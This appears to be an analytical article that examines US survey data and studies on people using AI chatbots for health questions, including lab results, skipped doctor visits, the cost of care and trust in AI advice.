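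OpenAI and West Health-Gallup also count different things. OpenAI's category includes people who want help with a medical bill or an insurance denial, which many survey respondents would not call health information. A company's records can count a person with two accounts as two people and a couple who share an account as one. They may also include nurses and medical students asking questions for work. ChatGPT's records leave out Gemini, Google's AI summaries and every other tool that West Health-Gallup's respondents could choose.

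*OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor* (Bove, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that three in five Americans said they had recently used AI for health or healthcare, about twice the share in the independent polls. According to Axios, the survey behind OpenAI's report questioned ChatGPT users. If the figure comes from that survey, it describes people who already use a chatbot and is in line with Pew's June survey, in which two-thirds of chatbot users had used one for at least one of the eight health reasons.

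## What people ask, and how AI fits around doctor visits

Recent AI health users asked most often about nutrition or exercise (59%) and physical symptoms (58%), according to West Health. Many also asked about medication side effects, test results and diagnoses. People usually have these questions after receiving care, though some ask about an over-the-counter cough syrup or a parent's illness. The popularity of these topics suggests that a good deal of AI use happens around medical care.

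KFF's poll of February and March 2026 covered a use that Gallup did not list: deciding whether to see a doctor or seek care. Over the past year, 16% of adults had used AI to help with this decision, more than half of the 29% who had used it for physical health at all. For mental health, 11% of adults had asked AI for advice or coping skills, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion.

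Most people took their questions to general-purpose tools. Among recent users, 61% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT and 55% used AI search summaries, while 7% did not know what they had used. If that 7% chose no other answer, at least 23% of recent users used both.

Few people used tools designed for medical questions. Only 2% of recent users used a mental health chatbot or app, although 24% asked about mental health, so roughly 11 in 12 of those who asked must have used something else. Only 4% used a symptom checker, although 58% asked about symptoms. Tests of specialised apps are therefore weak evidence about the answers most people get.

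### Why people ask AI

According to the release, recent users most often turned to AI for health advice because they wanted answers quickly (71%), wanted additional information (71%) or were curious about what it would say (67%). They also used it for research before (59%) or after (56%) seeing a doctor, and 42% wanted help outside normal business hours. Smaller shares mentioned cost, access or embarrassment.

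Gallup asked about each reason separately, and people could say yes to all of them. The twelve percentages in the release add up to 483%, so the average recent user said yes to almost five reasons, though some of those reasons may have mattered little.

KFF asked its respondents to separate major reasons from minor ones. Wanting quick or immediate information was again the most common reason, and 65% of users called it a major one. The next most common major reasons were wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%) and feeling more comfortable looking up health topics privately (36%). The news site TribLive reported a much higher share motivated by speed, about 90%, apparently by adding major and minor reasons together.

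Younger users were more likely to turn to AI for their own research before a visit. Of recent users under 30, 69% gave this reason, but only 43% of users aged 65 or older did. Raynes and Maese point out that the habit is common even in the older group. The 26-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance unless the groups were very small.

### Does AI mostly supplement care?

Raynes and Maese conclude that more Americans use AI to supplement healthcare visits than to replace them. They rely mainly on the 59% who did research before seeing a doctor and the 56% who did it afterwards. However, West Health-Gallup worded the first reason as "I prefer to research on my own before seeing a doctor", which states a preference. People could agree with this whether they had an appointment or had looked up a rash, decided it was harmless and stayed at home.

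The reason about doing research after a visit is better evidence, because it implies that the person has seen a doctor. But the visit could have happened long before the 30 days the question covered, and the wording again describes a preference.

West Health-Gallup's list of topics includes a more direct measure. Only 9% of all adults had used AI in the past 30 days to prepare for a doctor's visit. If recent users are about 40% of adults, that is about 22% of recent users. This may be too low, because some people with an upcoming appointment would have said yes to "physical symptoms" without thinking of their search as preparation. Even so, the gap between 22% and 59% suggests that much of the research "before seeing a doctor" was not for a particular appointment.

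West Health also says that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". It seems to have misread the West Health-Gallup question about skipped visits, to which 14% said yes and the rest said no, apart from a few who left it blank. A healthy person who never considered seeing a doctor would also say no. If 84% had seen a provider within 30 days, that would exceed the 80% of adults who told KFF they had sought health information from a professional over a year.

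KFF comes closer to measuring what people did after using AI. Among adults who had used it for physical health in the past year, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% said they followed up with a professional. The margins of sampling error are ±6 and ±8 points, respectively.

These figures could be misleading in either direction. Someone who followed up once in a year can answer yes, even if they asked AI about ten other problems and saw nobody about them. Some people who answer no have used AI to supplement a doctor's care. Swenson and Sanders interviewed Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who used AI to understand her lab results after seeing an endocrinologist. If she needed no further appointment, she could truthfully say that she had not followed up. Wilson also asks chatbots whether an ailment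 is worth taking time off work to see a doctor, so the same person can use AI both alongside doctor visits and in place of them.

Young adults are more likely to say they do research before seeing a doctor, but in KFF's results they seem less likely to see one afterwards. Of all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health, and 21% had used it without following up. So nearly six in ten young users did not follow up, compared with about four in ten users of all ages. Many of the young users who didn't may have had minor problems that needed no visit.

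AI probably supplements care for most of its users. The topics they ask about, KFF's follow-up rate and the fairly small share who report skipping a visit all support this. The 59% figure adds little to this evidence, and the 84% figure should not count towards it.

Gallup could test the claim better by asking recent users about the last health question they put to AI. It could ask whether they already had an appointment, whether they later saw a provider about the same problem, and what they would have done without AI. A second interview a month later would pick up visits made after the first. Medical records would be more reliable than memory, and researchers could use them to compare people who start using AI with similar people who do not. They would have to account for illness, which can lead people to both chatbots and doctors.

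### The benefits people report

Gallup also asked people whether AI had ever helped them in each of three ways. The table shows the answers from West Health-Gallup's database. The release gives 46% for the first "yes" figure, but its other two match the table.

| Has an AI tool or chatbot ever helped you… | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| feel more confident talking with a provider or asking questions? | 47% | 39% | 15% |
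| catch a health issue earlier than you otherwise would have? | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| avoid an unnecessary medical test or procedure? | 19% | 64% | 17% |

People can judge their own confidence, and AI could plausibly raise it by helping them prepare questions. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (2026) cites evidence that patients who bring a structured list of questions to a visit remember more of it and communicate better with the doctor. A chatbot can produce such a list in seconds. But feeling more confident does not guarantee a better visit, especially if the confidence comes from a wrong answer.

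Users are much less able to judge the other two benefits. To know that AI caught a problem earlier, they would have to know when they or a doctor would otherwise have noticed it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a changing mole and then learns it is skin cancer has good reason to credit the chatbot, but a partner might have pointed out the mole a week later, or a doctor might have seen it at the next check-up.

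An avoided test is even harder to judge, because there is no result to show whether it was necessary. Suppose two people decide against a scan after talking to a chatbot, and one of them has a tumour that the scan would have found. Both could believe for months that they had avoided an unnecessary test.

If people had taken this difficulty into account, many more of them should have been unsure about the last two benefits than about their own confidence, but the "not sure" shares are only 2 and 4 points higher. The 22% and 19% are therefore best read as the shares of users who credit AI with these benefits. The database shows no matching questions about needless worry or about tests that AI led people to have and that proved unnecessary, so it can't be used to estimate the net effect.

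### Lab results that arrive before the doctor calls

Reading test results is one of the clearest examples of AI use around medical care. When a laboratory finishes a blood test, the patient gets a notification and logs in to the portal, the website or app that holds their medical record, to find a table of values, some marked high or low. The doctor may not have looked at the results yet, but the patient can ask a chatbot to explain them, even in the evening.

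The marks for abnormal lab results are easy to misread. Laboratories commonly set the normal range to include 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person has a 5% chance of falling outside it on any one test. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal value is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests on the same blood sample are partly related, so the exact figure differs, but a long set of results will often contain a harmless mark. Whether a mark is harmless depends on the size of the deviation, the other values and the patient's history.

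US patients often see results this early because of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act prohibits information blocking, or practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. The regulations have applied since 5 April 2021. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that interprets them, does not require providers to send out results unasked. But once a patient requests a result, the provider must respond promptly, according to ONC's *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results* (2021).

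A hospital risks breaching that duty if it makes every patient wait for the doctor. ONC's *When would a delay in fulfilling a request for access* (2021) explains that a policy of withholding lab results for any length of time so that a clinician can review them first would probably count as interference. The same applies if a patient logs in and the portal does not show a result that the provider already has. Many health systems therefore release results as soon as they are ready.

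Bledsoe, Pandita and colleagues explain in *Updating the Information Blocking Rule* that a clinician can delay a particular result to protect a particular patient from serious harm, but cannot use this exception for routine tests in general. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *Information blocking rules update* that the US health department withdrew a proposed exception in December 2025 for patients who ask to wait until a doctor can discuss the result. Texas and Kentucky require a delay of about three days for reports likely to show cancer and for some genetic results. ONC had received more than 2,500 complaints about information blocking by July 2026, but no provider had been publicly penalized.

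Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026), in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, analysed 2024 federal survey answers from 6,045 adults who had had a medical test in the past year. Of these, 58% had read a result in the portal before hearing from their provider. Only 28% recalled getting a choice about whether to receive results that way.

Two-thirds of those who looked first said they understood the results and what they meant for their care "well" or "very well". The share was 77% among people with the highest digital literacy and 53% among those with the lowest. These are self-ratings, so someone who misread a result could still have reported understanding it. HealthDay's *More than 2 in 3 patients view test results before their doctor* (2026) covers a second analysis of the same federal survey. That analysis put the share who looked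 first at 69%. The higher figure probably comes from a narrower group of 4,982 respondents. Of those who looked first, 7% rated their understanding as poor.

ONC's *New Study Shows Patients Prefer Immediate Access to Test Results* describes a survey of about 8,000 portal users, more than 95% of whom wanted to keep receiving results immediately. According to *Patients' Understanding of Health Information in Online Medical Records and Patient Portals*, 40% of respondents to the same survey looked for more information after reading their results, often by searching the internet. All the respondents had already chosen to read results online, so the 95% figure largely leaves out people who dislike portals.

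People now use chatbots for some of those searches. In KFF's poll, 28% of people who used AI for health, or about 9% of all adults, said a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. TribLive reports 59%, which again seems to include minor reasons. KFF also found that 19% of adults had asked AI to explain a test, lab result or diagnosis in the past year.

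West Health-Gallup's figure for explanations of medical information, 18%, is almost as high as KFF's, although it covers only 30 days. One likely reason the figures are so close is that KFF counted only people who had already said they used AI for physical health.

### How well AI explains test results

There is more research on radiology reports than on blood tests. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies in which AI rewrote reports on X-rays and other scans in plain language. Patients and other lay readers rated how understandable the reports were from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 2.16 and the AI versions 4.04. Clinicians gave the AI versions 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy.

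About 7% of the rewritten reports contained an error. Clinically significant errors appeared in 0.9%, but that estimate comes from only two studies. The review excluded studies that looked only at conversations with chatbots, where a patient may leave out part of the report or ask a leading question, so the error rate at home could be different. Many of the included studies also used models that are now several generations old, so current tools may do better.

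Reports that feel clearer may not leave readers much better informed. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 803 people to read either an original brain scan report or the version an AI wrote when asked, "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" Readers of the AI version averaged 5.78 out of 7 on a quiz, and readers of the original averaged 5.61. Anxiety was almost identical in the two groups.

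That trial probably understates the benefit for people who struggle with medical language. About four in five participants had a university degree, and readers of the original already scored 80% on the quiz, which left little room for improvement. Participants were also reading about a stranger's brain, so the result on anxiety may not apply to someone waiting for news about their own.

*Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* tested five older models on 53 lab-result questions that patients had posted on Yahoo! Answers. GPT-4 did best, but it sometimes made incorrect statements or failed to consider the person's medical situation when interpreting a result. The paper also describes earlier research in which ChatGPT diagnosed liver injury from a single enzyme without considering the others. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but they still cannot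 account for a medication or an old result that the patient does not mention.

KFF Health News reported on a small Colorado study of ChatGPT summaries of 30 radiology reports. Patients found the summary clarifying in 108 of 118 responses, but only four patients took part, so this is much weaker evidence than the same answer from 108 people would be. Some responses indicated that the summary left the patient more confused. ChatGPT also sometimes gave a finding too much or too little weight, which can matter even when every sentence is correct.

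Some developers have put an AI assistant inside the portal, where it can work from the result itself. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (2026) reports that 77% of 131 adults who tried one were very or extremely likely to use it again. The researchers measured satisfaction and ease of use, which don't show whether the explanations were right.

Bledsoe and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how an explanation can do harm. A young woman with a history of trauma sees an abnormal cervical screening result in the evening, asks ChatGPT about the wording and assumes the worst. She has a mental health crisis and goes to the emergency room before her doctor has seen the result. They advise doctors to agree on a plan with the patient when they order the test, including what the possible results would mean, and to recommend that patients wait for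 their doctor's interpretation. The second part of this advice is harder to follow than the first because many patients look at their results before their doctor does.

### What physicians think

Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, told Swenson and Sanders that he loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions" because they have used AI. He also called AI "an assistant but not an expert" and said physicians need to stay involved.

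Many of his colleagues make a similar distinction. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of these, 70% thought patients' use of general chatbots for health information or decisions was positive or made no difference. The table shows how much they wanted patients to use AI for particular tasks, leaving out physicians with no strong feelings.

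| Task | Never or rarely want it | Sometimes or definitely want it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about medications and side effects | 17% | 68% |
| General health questions | 15% | 64% |
| Personalised questions about the patient's own health | 24% | 55% |
| Reviewing notes from the last visit | 22% | 50% |
| Interpreting lab results | 37% | 43% |
| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 35% | 40% |
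| Second opinions on a diagnosis or treatment | 40% | 37% |
| Interpreting radiology reports and images | 46% | 31% |
| Interpreting pathology results | 49% | 31% |

In its summary, the AMA overstates physicians' opposition to the last two uses. It says nearly half would "never" want patients to use AI for them, but that share includes those who chose "rarely", and only about a quarter chose "never".

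Patients and physicians agree most about medications. Nearly half of recent AI health users had asked about side effects, and two-thirds of physicians were comfortable with such questions. They agree less about symptoms, patients' second most common topic. Only 40% of physicians wanted patients to use AI to interpret new symptoms before a visit, though many people mean something close to this when they talk about doing their own research.

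Physicians hear about only part of this use. In the AMA survey, 30% thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so. Another 29% had never had a patient mention it. The survey was voluntary, so physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to answer it and to raise the subject with patients.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (2026), a small interview study at one centre, warns that patients who hide their chatbot use may bring false information into the consultation without the doctor knowing where it came from. The researchers suggest that clinicians ask about AI routinely and without judgement. Because they relied on interviews, they could not measure how often an AI answer improved a consultation or took up time the doctor needed for something else. Researchers could find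 out by recording visits and comparing those where patients brought an AI answer with similar visits where they did not.

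## People who use AI instead of seeing a doctor

Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent AI health users skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of AI, and they project that this amounts to 14 million adults. Both numbers come from a single question, in which West Health-Gallup asked whether information or advice from AI had at any point in that period kept people from seeing a provider they would otherwise have seen.

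A yes answer means that the respondent had planned to see a provider and did not go because of AI. The question counts people rather than visits, so someone who skipped three appointments counts once. It also doesn't distinguish skipped visits from postponed ones.

### How 14% becomes 14 million

West Health gives the 14% in the same release as its headline figure of 66 million people who have used AI for health. But 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million. The projection works if the base is the roughly 40% of adults who seem to have used AI for at least one health topic within 30 days:

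264 million adults × 0.40 × 0.14 = 14.8 million

Rounding can account for the small difference from 14 million. For example, unrounded shares of 39% and 13.6% would give 14.0 million. The people who skipped a visit are about 5% of all US adults.

About 340 of the 2,407 respondents said yes, so each of them represents roughly 40,000 adults. Neither sponsor publishes a range for the 14 million estimate, but the sampling range of 12% to 16%, combined with the smaller uncertainty about the base, gives about 12 million to 16 million people. This range accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for errors of memory or judgement.

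FOX 29 applied the 14% to all "the people who were polled". That would be about 37 million adults, which contradicts the 14 million in the station's next sentence.

The estimate also covers only one month. At least as many people must skip a visit at least once in a year, but multiplying the estimate by 12 would repeatedly count people who skip visits regularly.

### What a "no" means

West Health's figure of 84% who "still saw a healthcare provider" appears to be the share who answered no to this question, but answering no does not show that someone saw a provider. Raynes and Maese do not repeat the claim in Gallup's article.

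Some of the people who said no had seen a provider, some had been healthy all month, and others could not have seen a provider anyway. For example, an uninsured man with knee pain who cannot pay for an appointment might ask ChatGPT instead. He would truthfully answer no, because he would not have seen a provider even without ChatGPT. Most people would say he used AI instead of a doctor, but he is not counted in the 14%.

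The 14% also understates how often AI changed the plans of people who intended to see a provider, because it is a share of all recent users, including those who only asked about a workout. If 40 of every 100 recent users would have seen a provider that month without AI, and 14 of them stayed away, AI would have stopped about a third of the 40. If 70 would have gone, it would have stopped a fifth. West Health-Gallup could have measured this by adding a third answer, such as "I had no reason to see a provider".

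Even a fifth seems high. Some respondents may have said yes because they had thought about making an appointment, although they would probably not have made one.

### People who did not follow up

KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports higher percentages using a looser measure. Among adults who had used AI for physical health in the past year, 42% did not follow up with a doctor or other professional, compared with 58% of those who had used it for mental health.

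The first group is about 12% of all adults, more than twice the share who skipped a visit in the West Health-Gallup survey. KFF's question covered a year and included everyone who did not see a professional afterwards, whatever the reason. A person whose sore throat cleared up the next day counts, even if they never considered an appointment. The 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people replaced a doctor with AI, though it includes people like the man with knee pain.

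The 58% for mental health may include more people who used AI in place of professional care. A chatbot can't take a blood sample, but talking to one can meet some of the same needs as a therapy session, and some users talk to it for that purpose. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health, which suggests that some of them had few other options.

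Young adults stand out less for skipping follow-up on mental health than on physical health. KFF found that 28% of adults under 30 had used AI for mental health, and 16% had used it without following up. This means 57% of young users did not follow up, almost the same share as among users of all ages. Young adults make up a large part of those who don't follow up mainly because so many of them ask AI about mental health.

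### Cost, time and other barriers

Several reasons that recent users gave for using AI suggest they had trouble getting care or were reluctant to seek it. The table shows the figures from West Health's release.

| Reason for using AI in the past 30 days | Recent AI health users |
|---|---|
| Wanted help outside normal business hours | 42% |
| Did not want to pay for a doctor's visit | 27% |
| Did not have time to make an appointment | 21% |
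| Felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past | 21% |
| Too embarrassed to talk to a person | 18% |
| Could not access a doctor or provider | 16% |
| Unable to pay for a doctor's visit | 14% |

West Health presents most of these as reasons for turning to AI instead of a provider, but the survey question was only about why people had used AI. Someone who wanted help on a Sunday night may still have seen a doctor on Monday, so the most common reason in the table is weak evidence that people used AI instead of seeing a doctor. Being unable to pay is much stronger evidence, because people who couldn't pay for a visit probably didn't have one.

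The 14% who were unable to pay and the 14% who skipped a visit because of AI are different groups, and the matching figures are a coincidence. The groups may overlap, but the man with knee pain would be only in the first.

FOX 29 reported that over 40% of recent users did not want to pay or were unable to pay. The station seems to have added 27% and 14%. That works only if nobody gave both reasons, and West Health-Gallup let people say yes to both. The correct formula is:

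share giving either reason = share giving the first + share giving the second − share giving both

The share who were unable to pay or did not want to must be between 27%, if everyone who was unable to pay also said they did not want to, and 41%, if no one gave both answers. It is probably well below 41%, because the two answers naturally overlap. The seven rows of the table add up to 159% because users could give more than one reason. Neither sponsor has published the share of recent users who gave at least one of these reasons, but it must be at least 42%.

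In a KFF survey, 18% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt its information was as reliable as a provider's, and 65% called this a major or minor reason. This reason comes closer to describing AI as a replacement for a doctor. People who gave it may have had good access to care and still seen less need for it.

### Why poorer users are more likely to mention cost

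The share of recent users who turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit fell as household income rose. It was 32% among those with incomes below $24,000 a year, 21%, 14%, 9% and 8% in the next four income groups, and 2% among those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

These figures are percentages of recent AI health users at each income level. The sponsors introduce them as percentages of "adults", which could suggest that a third of the poorest Americans use AI because they cannot afford a doctor. The six figures average about 14%, the same as for all recent users, while only about 6% of all adults gave this reason.

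Sampling error cannot explain the overall pattern, but the difference between 9% and 8% could easily be due to chance. If the lowest and highest income groups each had only 200 respondents, the margins of error would be about ±10 points for the 32% and ±3 points for the 2%.

KFF asked a different question and found a similar pattern. Among all users, 19% said that not being able to afford a provider was a major reason for using AI, as did 32% of those with household incomes under $40,000. Having no regular provider or not being able to get an appointment was a major reason for 18% of all users. This answer varied more by age than by income. It was given by 38% of users under 30 and 6% of those aged 50 and over, compared with 25% of lower-income users.

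KFF's results show that trouble finding or affording care matters far more to young users of AI than to older ones, partly because young adults have lower incomes and are less likely to have insurance. But most users under 30 did not call either problem a major reason for using AI, and those who did could name several other major reasons. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* therefore goes too far when it concludes from these results that a generation of adults is turning to AI because they cannot find or afford traditional care.

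The link with income also appears among people who use social media for health information. In May 2026, KFF asked these users whether a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not afford one. 25% of those with incomes under $40,000 said it was, compared with 19% of those in between and 6% of those with incomes of $90,000 or more. People who have trouble getting care seem to use whatever free sources they can find, including AI.

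These income figures are compatible with Pew's finding that upper-income adults are the most likely to use chatbots for health. Pew measured how many people use chatbots for health, while the figures above show why users turn to AI. As a rough calculation, 48 out of 100 upper-income adults use chatbots for health, and if 2% of them do so because they cannot pay for a visit, that is about one person. Out of 100 lower-income adults, 28 use chatbots for health, and if 32% of them do so because of cost, that is about nine people. The surveys define income differently, so the exact counts matter less than the large gap between them.

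Pew also found that 22% of all adults use chatbots to get health information at little or no cost. That is about two-thirds of those who use chatbots for health, a far larger share than mentioned cost in the other surveys. But Pew asked about the price of information, and free information can also appeal to people who can afford a doctor, so the figure does not show that two-thirds of users cannot afford care.

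Paying for care has become harder since the West Health-Gallup survey. Enhanced federal subsidies for Affordable Care Act insurance expired at the end of 2025, and Bove reported in January 2026 that millions of Americans faced sharply higher insurance costs. Swenson and Sanders wrote in April that federal policy and market factors were raising costs and making care harder to get.

Gallup finished its interviews on 22 December 2025, before the new insurance prices took effect. KFF asked its questions about two months after the change, but its wording differed too much from Gallup's to show whether more people now use AI because of cost. In May, KFF asked about cost only as a reason for using social media. More people may well be using AI because of cost than West Health-Gallup found, but these surveys cannot confirm it.

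### A needless appointment saved, or needed care missed

Skipping a visit can be a good decision. Rakesia Wilson, the assistant principal who asks chatbots whether an ailment is worth time off work, told Swenson and Sanders that she sometimes works up to 70 hours a week. If the ailment is minor, skipping the visit saves her the time and the fee, and another patient can have the appointment.

Using AI instead of seeing a doctor can also be dangerous. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. In July 2026 a Florida man alleged that medical advice from ChatGPT had discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly led to his death after a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In October the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, alleged that ChatGPT had given dangerous and inaccurate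 advice. Two allegations cannot show how often such harm occurs.

Tiffany Davis, the Texas woman taking weight-loss injections, told Swenson and Sanders that ChatGPT lets her know "if something's serious or not", and she usually consults it before making an appointment. Mild nausea is common with these drugs and often passes, but severe stomach pain can be a sign of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas that needs prompt treatment. Whether she is right to stay at home depends on the symptom, how well she describes it and how accurately ChatGPT rates its urgency.

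Even a reasonable answer can be dangerous. Naheed Ali, a physician in Miami, gave Tanatarova the example of someone who types that they are tired all the time and asks which supplements would help. They will probably get a list that includes iron, vitamin B12 and vitamin D. That may answer the question reasonably well, but it might not mention thyroid problems, sleep apnea or depression, which need a proper assessment. The person may feel that they have dealt with the problem and see no reason to make an appointment.

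The West Health-Gallup survey did not cover what symptoms people had when they skipped a visit, or what happened to them afterwards. Respondents could not always have known the outcome, because a missed illness may take longer than 30 days to become apparent.

The total of 14 million is also little help in estimating harm or benefit. The survey contains nothing from which to estimate how many of these people were right to stay at home, but if, for illustration, 95% were, 700,000 would still have missed care they needed in a single month. Most of them might recover or see a doctor a week later, but a small number of missed heart attacks could outweigh the benefit of millions of avoided appointments.

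The survey also does not show that 14 million more people stayed away from doctors than would have before chatbots existed. People have been talking themselves out of appointments for decades after a web search or a chat with a relative. Respondents probably imagine that without AI they would have gone to the doctor, but some would have searched Google and stayed at home.

Some people also go to a doctor because of what AI tells them, and the center's database does not seem to include a question about that. More people may use AI to decide whether to see a doctor than to avoid seeing one. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and in KFF's March poll 7% had used AI in the past year to decide whether to seek professional mental health care. Some of them must have decided to go, which can also be a mistake. Andrew Elnazir, a dentist,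 told Tanatarova that patients now arrive worried that they need a lot of work because a chatbot misread a photo of their teeth, when a dark spot may only be a stain.

*Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that 22.3% of participants in a Saudi survey had postponed a visit to a physician because AI reassured them, while 25.3% had sought medical care because AI recommended it. These shares are close, so the total number of visits might hardly have changed. The balance could differ in the United States, where cost gives people another reason to accept reassurance. Even if the total stayed the same, it would be a problem if the people who postponed visits were the ones who needed treatment.

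### Studies of delayed care and actual visits

Hutnyan wrote in *Patient use of AI chatbots* (September 2026) that researchers still know "next to nothing" about patients who use AI for their own care. Few studies have looked at whether using AI changes how often people see a doctor, and the two most relevant come from China.

*Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,460 Chinese adults conducted between December 2024 and May 2025. Of these, 11.6% said advice from ChatGPT had at some point caused them to postpone or cancel medical care. Since 62% of the sample had used AI for health advice, this is about 19% of users.

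West Health-Gallup's 14% for a single month looks high next to the Chinese survey's 19% for any time in the past. American users may be more willing to skip a visit, or may ask AI more often. The Chinese sample is also a poor basis for comparison because it consisted of volunteers recruited through social media and hospital websites, a third of whom were students.

Cai and colleagues found that each step up a six-point scale of AI use was associated with 39% higher odds of having delayed care. People with a chronic disease had 43% higher odds than people without one. They suggest that patients with stable conditions may take AI's reassurance as a sign that they are safe. That is plausible, but people who dislike going to the doctor may also use AI more, in which case the chatbot is not the reason they stay away. Part of the link with frequent use also seems built into the data, because people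 who had never asked AI about their health could hardly have delayed care on its advice.

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. For *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues worked with a large public hospital in Sichuan Province in June 2025. Patients booked 12,498 appointments online with 117 doctors, and the researchers gave them access to a medical chatbot for a randomly chosen half of those appointments. These patients received a link right after booking, on average about a day before the visit. The researchers then compared the hospital's records for the two groups.

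Access to the chatbot did not keep people away from their appointments. Patients kept 5,828 appointments in the chatbot group and 5,838 in the other group. But patients used the chatbot before only 17% of visits in the chatbot group, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. If one chatbot user in 20 had stayed at home because of it, attendance in the whole group would have fallen by less than one percentage point, and a trial of this size can only detect differences of about one point or more.

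The patients in the trial had also already decided to see a doctor. Davis and Wilson consult AI before they make an appointment, and the trial did not include people who did the same and then decided not to make one. The trial is therefore good evidence that a chatbot rarely makes people abandon a visit they have booked, but weak evidence about how it affects the decision to book.

Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. This result was only marginally significant, and not significant once the researchers accounted for similarities between patients of the same doctor. If the effect is real, the first visit may have gone better, or patients may have felt less need to come back. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of better health. Between October and December, three to six months after the trial, the two groups visited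 the hospital about equally often.

Access to the chatbot changed the care patients received during visits more than the number of visits. It reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending did not change significantly.

These changes match the advice patients received. The chatbot recommended diagnostic tests without any warning in 94.5% of its mentions of them, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. Chen and colleagues sent the same opening questions to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all six recommended tests far more freely than drugs. People usually need a provider to get a test, so such advice should lead some users to make an appointment they would not otherwise have made.

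Some patients who saw a doctor may also have relied on AI in place of the doctor's judgement. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with chatbot access said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of those without it. But only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the hospital's records showed no meaningful difference between the groups in whether patients bought the drugs or completed the tests the doctor ordered.

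## Trust, unsafe advice and sharing medical records

Raynes and Maese report that 33% of people who recently used AI for health advice trust the accuracy of the information it gives, 33% neither trust nor distrust it, and 34% distrust it. Only 4% trust it strongly.

The margin of sampling error for results near 33% is about ±3 points, so the survey cannot show whether more users trust or distrust AI. The margin for the 4% who strongly trust it is only about ±1 point, so strong trust is clearly rare.

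Other surveys found much more favourable views. KFF reports that 69% of adults who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of people who used chatbots for health considered the information at least somewhat helpful. The pollsters asked different people different questions, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

### Why other surveys find more trust

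West Health-Gallup asked how much people "trust or distrust the accuracy" of AI health information and advice, and its five answers included "neither trust nor distrust". KFF asked whether people trusted AI tools to provide reliable information. Its answers ranged from "a great deal" to not at all, with no neutral option, so people without a firm view had to choose between trust and distrust.

Without West Health-Gallup's neutral option, about 50% of users would have said they trusted AI if those who chose it had split evenly, and 66% if all of them had leaned towards trust. The neutral option could therefore explain much of the gap with KFF, but probably not all of it.

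The two surveys also defined users differently. KFF's 69% describes the 29% of adults who said they had used AI for physical health in the past year. West Health-Gallup's recent users seem to be about 40% of adults, because its list of topics also picked up people who had only asked about a workout. These additional users may think more like non-users, of whom only 18% told KFF they trusted AI for health information. In that case, trust in the larger group would be:

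(29 × 69% + 11 × 18%) ÷ 40 = 55%

That leaves a gap of 22 points between 55% and West Health-Gallup's 33%. The neutral option would account for the whole gap if two-thirds of the people who chose it would otherwise have said they trusted AI. This calculation is rough because no survey has measured trust among the additional users, but it shows that both results could be correct.

The same method suggests that about 33% of all adults trust AI for health information by KFF's measure. This equals West Health-Gallup's figure for recent users only by coincidence. KFF found a similar gap for mental health, where 62% of users and 16% of non-users trusted AI. People who trust AI are probably more willing to try it, and good experiences may then increase their trust, but a single poll cannot separate the two effects.

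The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,653 adults in April 2025 and found that 63% considered AI-generated health information reliable. The center's summary applies this figure to "most Americans", but the full text applies it to people who search for health information online. If that group is the 79% of adults who said they were likely to search online, about half of all adults considered the information reliable.

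It also matters whether a survey asks if AI health information is accurate, helpful or satisfying. An explanation of a cholesterol result can be helpful if it gives someone a good question for their doctor, even if one sentence is wrong. Digital Health Insights reports that only 18% of users told Pew they considered AI health information highly accurate. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 47% called it extremely or very helpful. In KFF's survey, 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about their physical health, though only 19% were very satisfied.

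KFF's earlier polling suggests that people are more cautious when asked about accuracy. In a 2024 question with no neutral option, KFF found that 56% of AI users were not confident that health information from chatbots was accurate. However, that group included people who used AI for other purposes, and chatbots have improved since then.

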